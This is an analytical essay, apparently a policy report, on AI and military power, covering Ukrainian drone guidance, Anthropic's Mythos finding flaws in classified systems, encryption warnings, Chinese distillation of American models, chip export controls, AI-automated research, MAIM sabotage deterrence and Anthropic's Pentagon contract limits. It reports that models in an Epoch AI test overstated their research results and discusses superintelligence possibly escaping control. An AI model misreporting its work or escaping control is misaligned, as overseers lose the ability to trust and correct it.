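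AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

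The hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in high figures. Crews may also reserve the better drones for clearer targets. Still, the improvement is so large that most of the saving would remain even if the rates were exaggerated by a fair amount.

Ukraine bought its first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the roughly two million drones it built that year. Nearly all the drones that had transformed the war by then had no AI. Use had grown by May 2026, when *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) described the Hornet. Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards an area more than 100 miles away, where they find and track Russian supply vehicles themselves. Their makers trained the software on thousands of hours of wartime footage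 of Russian equipment, which no commercial laboratory could have collected in peacetime.

Ukrainian forces have also captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, but that doesn't mean the machines were autonomous. CSIS found no weapon in Ukraine that independently finds, selects and attacks its targets, and people steered the robots by remote control in a similar assault in 2024. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain because an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could send a drone towards friendly troops or civilians.

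Each side keeps finding answers to the other's technology, and many of them don't involve AI. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Ukraine also jams the satellite navigation of Russian guided bombs, but Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the bombs became much more accurate in 2026, which researchers attribute to upgraded satellite guidance. By September Ukraine was destroying 55% of Russia's fast jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that President Zelensky, citing Russian documents, said Russia was planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Since 45 of every 100 drones still get through, Russia can make up for the losses by building more.

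Cheap, well-adapted technology matters more for guiding drones than having the best general-purpose model. A frontier model wouldn't fit on a $500 drone, and a small one that reliably recognises a truck is enough. Ukraine's advantage comes from combat footage, engineers who talk to soldiers, and factories that can change a design quickly, which is close to what Ding and Dafoe would predict. Larger models are useful behind the front. One Ukrainian system transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages, and its founder says it replaces 99% of the human work in transcription. A better model should improve this work and could also help engineers write drone software faster.

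Ukraine's drone campaign also shows that hitting many targets does not necessarily mean success. Its drones struck more than 200,000 targets in June 2026, according to StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026). That is about fifteen times the American total for 38 days in Iran, although a target in Ukraine may be a single soldier and one in Iran a missile base. The attacks have pushed Russian supplies farther from the front, which is a military gain, but the two armies were still fighting in December.

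### Frontier models in cyber defence

The link between a commercial lead in AI and a military one is most direct in cyber operations. A model that a company trains for ordinary programming can also find flaws in an enemy's software, so the armed forces need much less extra engineering than they do for a drone, whose maker has to fit a model to a camera, a motor and a warhead.

The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company withheld from general release. In May 2026 the Pentagon was using it to find and patch software flaws across the government, according to *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps*, a wire story carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. At the same time, the Pentagon was planning to stop using Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a "national security moment". He also said Anthropic's advantage was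 temporary because other American companies would soon have similar models.

In June a US official revealed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. It found them during a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker, according to *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). The head of the NSA reportedly said that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026).

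If the remark is accurate, it is the strongest evidence so far that a frontier model alone can change what a security agency can do. But a red team may start inside a classified network, while a foreign attacker would first have to reach it, and governments usually keep such networks apart from the internet. The result also depends on how well the systems' owners had maintained them, which is unclear from the remark.

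CISA, the civilian agency that protects federal networks, has also scanned government code with Mythos. Two sources said the scans had already found many vulnerabilities, according to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Reuters reporting. The agency hasn't disclosed how serious the vulnerabilities were.

Finding a flaw protects a system only once someone fixes it. Michael pointed out that AI lets defenders find and patch old flaws faster and lets attackers exploit them faster. If an American agency gets a model four months before a rival has an equal one, and every repair takes two months, the lead is very valuable because the agency can repair its systems in that time. If a repair takes a year, because the flaw is in a weapon that engineers can update only during scheduled maintenance, the agency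 will still be exposed for about eight months after the rival catches up, and the lead will help mainly with attacks on other countries' networks.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the NSA was testing Mythos's ability to break into well-protected foreign networks, and that a recently departed official said giving up the model would be "unilateral disarmament". No results are public. The article also gives a reason not to exaggerate the importance of having the best model. Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, before any such model existed.

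The armed forces can sometimes adopt commercial models quickly. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, whereas staff had waited nearly seven months for ChatGPT.

### The encryption warnings

In late 2026, AI companies' work on mathematics raised doubts about encryption, which protects military orders and bank payments. The public heard about two separate matters within three days and often confused them.

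On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. The result surprised cryptographers but puts no system in danger today. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) quantum bits, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

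Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about cryptographic algorithms but gave no details, CNA reported in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NSA called the threat significant, but in a joint statement with two other government bodies on the same day, it denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat".

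ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thinks the two statements answer different questions. Well-implemented encryption still works today. But spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a way to break the code. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If a secret has to last *x* years, replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years, the secret is in danger when

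*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a warship's design has to stay secret for 20 years and the navy needs five years to replace its encryption, an attack that becomes possible in 24 years could expose the design while it still needs to be secret. AI progress may have reduced the time left before such an attack. Governments can only shorten the time they take to replace encryption. The NSA has therefore told the operators of national security systems, which include weapons and military command networks, to list where they use vulnerable encryption and plan to replace hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Britain kept its existing targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else.

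VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the warnings had a longer history. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

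This episode supports the White House's argument that a leading country is less likely to be surprised. American companies told American officials about the danger, apparently months before the public learned of it. But the lead also created something worth stealing, which could hurt the United States as much as anyone because its armed forces and economy rely on the same encryption. The administration responded by asking its best laboratories to stop, although it had earlier ordered every agency to move faster.

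### Wars between unequal or second-tier powers

No two leading AI powers have fought each other yet. When one side is stronger in almost every way, it is hard to tell which strengths mattered. Biddle saw this problem in the Gulf War, and it also applies to the campaign against Iran, which had nothing comparable to Maven and couldn't keep American and Israeli aircraft away. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but neither builds the best models. The cyber cases involve a frontier model, but the known results come from Americans testing American systems.

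In a war between the United States and China, each side would try to blind the other's satellites, cut its data links and plant false information in its databases. As far as the public knows, Maven has never worked under such an attack. Chinese commanders would have their own AI, and the two countries' hackers would be using models only months apart in capability. Speed might matter much more than it did against Iran, because the side that found the other's ships first could fire first, but it might matter less if both sides ran short of missiles within weeks.

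The Pentagon presumably knows how many of the 1,000 targets on the first day came from Maven's suggestions, how long people spent reviewing each one, and how many turned out to be mistakes. Publishing those figures could settle some of the uncertainty.

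## How long does a lead last, and could one be decisive?

American officials disagree about how long a lead in AI lasts. In May 2026 Emil Michael called Anthropic's advantage in cyber models temporary. A few weeks later Trump promised an AI advantage over all adversaries that would be "decisive and enduring". Michael's remark fits the view that rivals copy what works, so every lead erodes. Trump's promise can come true only if something stops the copying or makes the lead grow faster than rivals can follow, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research.

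### How rivals catch up

Distillation is the cheapest way to catch up. A developer sends a leading model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to imitate them. One expensive query produces an example that the developer can reuse for years. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further.

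Distillation replaces only part of a model's training. Developers must first train a new model on trillions of words of text, which takes enormous computing power. The teacher model's answers help mostly at the end, when developers train the new model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, compares the $600 cost of a 2023 Stanford model with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama, which exaggerates the saving because the Stanford team started from Llama. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

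Companies also give away much of what they know. The Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models in November 2023, eight months after its founding, with a model that used some of the technology in Meta's Llama. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that industry insiders then put China at least a year behind in generative AI. When OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, programmers there switched mainly to Meta's free models. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* reports that within a year, Chinese companies had open models of their own that were among the best in the world.

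Know-how also spreads when people change jobs. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers can take ideas from one laboratory to another. That mainly helps American rivals, but some secrets have gone abroad. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

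Stealing a model's weights would close a gap fastest, because the thief gets the finished model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need many chips to run it for a whole army. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has ended, but outsiders can't tell whether the leaks happened, because successful spies would keep them secret.

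### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models each company allegedly used. For example, the agencies said DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

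The companies allegedly hid these requests by creating fake accounts and using resellers that strip out customers' details. Some also prompted a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, reasoning that providers usually conceal. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data the company had taken.

They were more cautious about the Chinese government, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reported that they also called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Reuters found that, in its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

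China's government had already answered similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 27 July its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charges had no evidence or legal basis, that distillation was common, and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. In talks at Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

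The ministry has a point about the technique. Distillation is legal, and American laboratories routinely use it on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competitors. Breaking those terms may be grounds for a lawsuit, but neither country's law clearly defines distillation, according to a Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). That helps to explain why the companies lobbied instead of suing. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged politicians not to restrict a normal method, though Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that Chinese developers want. But using fake accounts to get around a ban is hard to describe as standard practice.

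Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and money. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass a test. If the comparison holds, distilled models' test scores may overstate what they have learned.

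In February Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the policy journal Just Security. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the laboratories collected about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 900 times as many. Claude's answers therefore can't have replaced most of the training. But the Shanghai project used only about ten thousand examples, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning late in training could greatly improve a model.

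Better defences against distillation would settle some of this argument. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expects companies that depend on distillation to struggle as American laboratories get better at detecting it. The three agencies suggested quietly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which The Next Web criticised because a wrongly suspected customer would never find out. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to get important new models before the public does. Nobody can distil a model before it is available, so American forces would have a head start, but the developer would lose sales until the public release.

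### Did the chip controls work?

Using a copied method still takes computing power, and for four years the United States has tried to limit China's supply of it. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS was targeting chips it considered "critical for military advantage", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Chips seemed easier to control than ideas because few companies can make the best ones and they can't be downloaded.

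The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS adds chips redesigned to fit under the first limits, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extends controls worldwide and adds the weights of some closed models | Tighter |
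| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales with a licence | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

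The first version of the rule had an obvious gap. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips to meet the limit and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. The 2023 rule closed that gap, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

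A January 2026 rule allowed Nvidia to export up to half as many H200 chips to China as it sold in the United States. Exporters also had to certify that these sales wouldn't make American customers wait longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justified the sales as a way to secure the benefits of American AI leadership, the same goal officials had given for banning them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should stay reliant on American technology instead of developing its own. Supporters of strict controls answer that Xi Jinping decided on self-reliance long ago and will buy American chips only until he can do without them.

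The US tightened its policy again after investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him within weeks. On 16 November BIS issued the rule on rented computing. BIS also required licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely smuggling routes, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

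The new rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips, far fewer than a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the same document that restricts access to chips also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, which are produced by training on such chips.

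ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all China's AI computing power, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, every ten percentage points of this rented supply that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by more than five months. Model capabilities may be delayed less than computing power, because Chinese developers can copy others' work. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could try to use that exemption for other work.

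The best evidence that the controls have slowed China comes from Chinese engineers. Staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said that shortages of computing power had repeatedly delayed new models over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3, and DeepSeek limited how much text its chatbot would read to free chips for training. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. One of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. After the November rule, Tencent's president said "It sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

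Companies have some reason to blame the controls for their own delays, but it's hard to see why they would invent a shortage that drives customers away.

Many restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there, which is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The gap between the two countries' models shrank from a year or more to several months while the controls were in force. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

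There is less evidence that the controls created China's chip industry. The Chinese government has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund to develop semiconductors, an effort that began eight years before the first control. The controls have made that effort more urgent. Chinese technology companies used to treat domestic chips as a back-up, but DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 performs well, it will show that China can train a frontier-scale model without Nvidia's. But China is still about ten years behind in making the best chips, and it can't buy the machines that would help it catch up.

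So the controls probably slow China now and strengthen its chip industry later. Whether they benefit the United States overall depends on when a lead matters most. If the next two or three years will decide who dominates, a six-month delay matters a great deal, even if China has excellent chips by 2036. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States may be giving up its best customers and its influence over Chinese companies for a short head start.

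### When AI does the research

The argument that the next few years will be decisive depends on AI taking over AI research. A laboratory could then use computing power to run more AI researchers, and its lead could grow instead of shrinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and traces it through the writings of Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive) and others. Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". The argument needs six premises.

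1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up so much that a lead of months becomes a huge gap in ability.
3. Rivals can't copy or steal their way back.
4. The leader's AI invents weapons or defences that make existing forces obsolete.
5. The leader can build and use them before its rivals respond.
6. The leader keeps control of its AI.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence about a year after AGI. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he took the third premise seriously enough to want far better security at American laboratories, because a rival that stole the weights would share the benefits of the lead. He also thought that controlling superintelligence would be hard but probably possible. People who think it would escape control reject the last premise and don't think it matters which country builds it first.

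Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made a more cautious version of the argument in 2025. They listed five problems that AGI could create for national security: "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, help for non-experts who want weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. Mitre asked senators to imagine a country that could summon a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said AGI "might" give the first country to reach it a significant advantage through a sudden, decisive weapon. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he treated this as a possibility to plan for. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) includes his warning that reducing one of the five risks could worsen another. For example, a government that hides its progress to prevent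 theft may frighten rivals who can't see how far it has got.

A lead of months might matter so much because AI could speed up the leader's research. Suppose the leader's research becomes *k* times faster once its AI reaches a certain level, and the follower reaches that level *L* months later. By then, the leader is ahead by as much progress as it used to make in *k* × *L* months.

| Speed-up in research | Gap after a 4-month lead | Gap after an 8-month lead |
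|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months of ordinary progress | 8 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 80 months |

The follower's research then speeds up too, and it still reaches each new level *L* months after the leader, but each of those months contains more progress. Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger belief, that any gap could only widen once this process starts. For that to happen, the leader would need a further advantage, such as having many more chips or keeping its discoveries secret. Copying would still limit the gap, but less than it does today. A rival that needed four months to copy each new model would be far behind if those four months contained three years of progress.

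The size of the speed-up is the main uncertainty. If AI takes over a share *p* of research work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Even if Claude had done that share instantly, research would have become only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 90% of the work. The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a task isn't the same as doing all of it. But if the share kept rising at anything like the rate since February, it would soon reach 90%.

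Results on real research problems are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method. Models have solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but an idea for training a better model usually needs an experiment. Large experiments take weeks and thousands of chips, and adding more AI researchers doesn't change that. People who expect rapid progress reply that AI could design better chips, but the factories to make them would still take years to build.

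Forecasters have nevertheless become much more confident. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Previously, the member of the group who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. It based the change largely on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. A forecast that moves this far in one update could move again, in either direction, but it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the first premise as far-fetched.

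### From better AI to dominance

A country whose AI was years ahead of everyone else's would still have to turn that lead into power over states with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought this was possible because better sensors might find hidden submarines and missile launchers, robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and superhuman hackers might disable the systems that order a counterattack.

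An attacker would need near-perfect reliability. If a rival has *n* warheads and the attacker stops each with probability *r*, the chance that none gets through is *r*ⁿ. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in 2025. An attacker who stopped each of 600 warheads with 99% reliability would have only a 0.24% chance of stopping them all, and on average six would land. With 99.9% reliability, the chance of stopping them all would still be only about 55%. No leader could test such an attack in advance.

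The formula assumes that failures are independent, but a cyberattack might exploit a single flaw in China's command network to stop every launch at once. This is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, because software is quick to make and needs no factory. A nuclear state that feared such an attack could keep some of its forces off the network, or authorise commanders to fire if they lost contact. These measures make accidental war more likely, but they also make it very hard to plan an attack that would prevent retaliation.

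Slow weapons production can hinder or help the country that leads in AI. Generous and colleagues point out that the US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, while even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. A country with superb AI designs would still need years to build new submarines. But if its AI finds a weakness in a rival's submarines, the rival can't fix it quickly. An advantage could therefore appear suddenly when an attack needs only software but the defence needs new hardware. Generous and colleagues propose preparing several different means of retaliation so that one discovery couldn't defeat them all, though they admit that this might start an arms race.

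AI can shorten some of the testing that weapons need. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. With computing speed doubling every 18 months, better hardware alone would have taken about 23 years to match that. Similar models could help design missiles or armour. They also cite the discovery of nearly 400,000 stable new materials, which would once have taken more than a century. But most of these materials are only predictions, and somebody has to make and test a material before putting it in a missile. AI helps most with problems where solutions are cheap to check, such as breaking a code, because a laboratory can try a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

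Rivals would respond in the meantime. They could spread out their forces, use decoys or find simple countermeasures, like the fibre-optic drones in Ukraine. They might also have AI good enough to help. A defender doesn't need equally good AI if its task is easier, and keeping a few missiles hidden is easier than finding all of them.

The closest historical comparison is America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which gave it much less control over the Soviet Union than the theory of dominance would suggest. The United States couldn't prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. It had only about fifty bombs in 1948 and didn't want to start another war. An AI advantage might be broader, because the same systems could improve weapons, factories and intelligence at once.

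Better AI could bring large military gains even if it couldn't overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A country might win a naval war near Taiwan because it found ships faster and hacked communications better, without either side using nuclear weapons. That would be an important advantage, but the country still couldn't simply impose its will on a nuclear rival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival might act before it knows whether the leader's advantage is decisive. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, based a proposal on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compared a country that alone had superintelligence with the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They argued that a state expecting the Aztecs' fate would have strong reasons to sabotage the leading project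 before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter states from openly seeking a monopoly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that AI powers could already sabotage one another's projects. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying, then secretly damage a rival's training runs through hackers or insiders. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb them. Governments could make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

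The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust and gives the leader a reason to reassure others about its intentions. Sabotage has also worked before without starting a war. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges. But Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium, and its dispute with the two countries eventually became a war.

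Advances in AI are harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres that use as much power as a city, but they can't show whether a data centre's chips are running a shopping assistant or designing the next generation of AI. The crucial advance might be a better algorithm that needs no new data centre. A spy inside the laboratory could help, but the measures that protect a laboratory against theft would also keep out spies.

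Even a perfectly informed government wouldn't know when to act, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. If China's leaders had known in August that Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, they would still have had to decide whether to attack then or wait until it led half. Attacking early would risk war over what might be ordinary commercial progress, and waiting might leave it too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that some uncertainty about the threshold for attack helps deterrence, because a careful rival stays well below it. But companies competing for customers every month are unlikely to be so careful.

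Escalation is the most serious problem. Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to strike only after an attack on its own country, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, against civilian companies in a nuclear-armed country, because of something they might invent. That country might see the strike as the start of a war. The attack might also achieve little, since a company can keep copies of its model weights in several places and resume training elsewhere within weeks, so the saboteur would have to attack repeatedly. A government that doubts superintelligence is near has no reason to take these risks, and Chan, a China specialist, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about a race to AGI.

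The threat of sabotage could plausibly discourage a government from announcing a huge project to dominate the world through AI. It seems a much weaker deterrent to the steady progress that private companies in several countries are actually making toward AI that improves itself.

### What would favour each picture

The lag in months can't show by itself whether leads compound or erode. In the calculation above, it stays the same even as the leader's advantage in ability grows, because each month contains more progress. The gap in ability is more informative. In CAISI's test, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points while the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. If the monthly rise became much larger as AI took over more research, and the gap in points grew with it, that would suggest that leads compound. If the gap in points kept shrinking while American laboratories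 automated their work, that would suggest that leads erode. A growing gap alone could simply mean that the chip controls had started to work.

Rapid compounding of a lead would become much more likely if a model invented a training method as good as the best human one it had not seen. If Chinese models kept pace after American companies had blocked most distillation, or if DeepSeek V5 did well on Huawei's chips, a lead would seem more likely to erode than to compound. AI that cut the time to build a submarine or modify a warhead from ten years to two would remove one of the main obstacles to a decisive military advantage.

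All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. If companies keep their strongest models for internal research, the measured gap could stay small while the real one grows. Rivals would have less to copy, and their governments would have to guess how far behind they are.

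## Who controls a military capability that private companies own?

A country can lead the world in AI while its government controls very little of it. Governments often favour leading companies as national champions, which represent the country in an important industry, but a government can depend on a champion without being able to command it. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 to the Pentagon's requirements, earns most of its revenue from the US government and needs official permission to sell the fighter abroad, so it can't easily refuse the Pentagon. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, about one ten-thousandth of the company's value when its shares began trading in November 2026. The company was then worth almost $2 trillion, according to a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

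In his and Horowitz's assessments, Vinh Nguyen described the United States as one of the largest customers for a technology that it didn't design, can't replicate and can't easily give up. China's government has more ways to make a company cooperate than the US government does. Anthropic has sued the Pentagon twice, while a Chinese developer could hardly sue the PLA and win.

### Two limits on Claude

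American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic let the agencies use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted those terms. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of checks and signed a $200 million agreement with it in July 2025.

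That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to that use.

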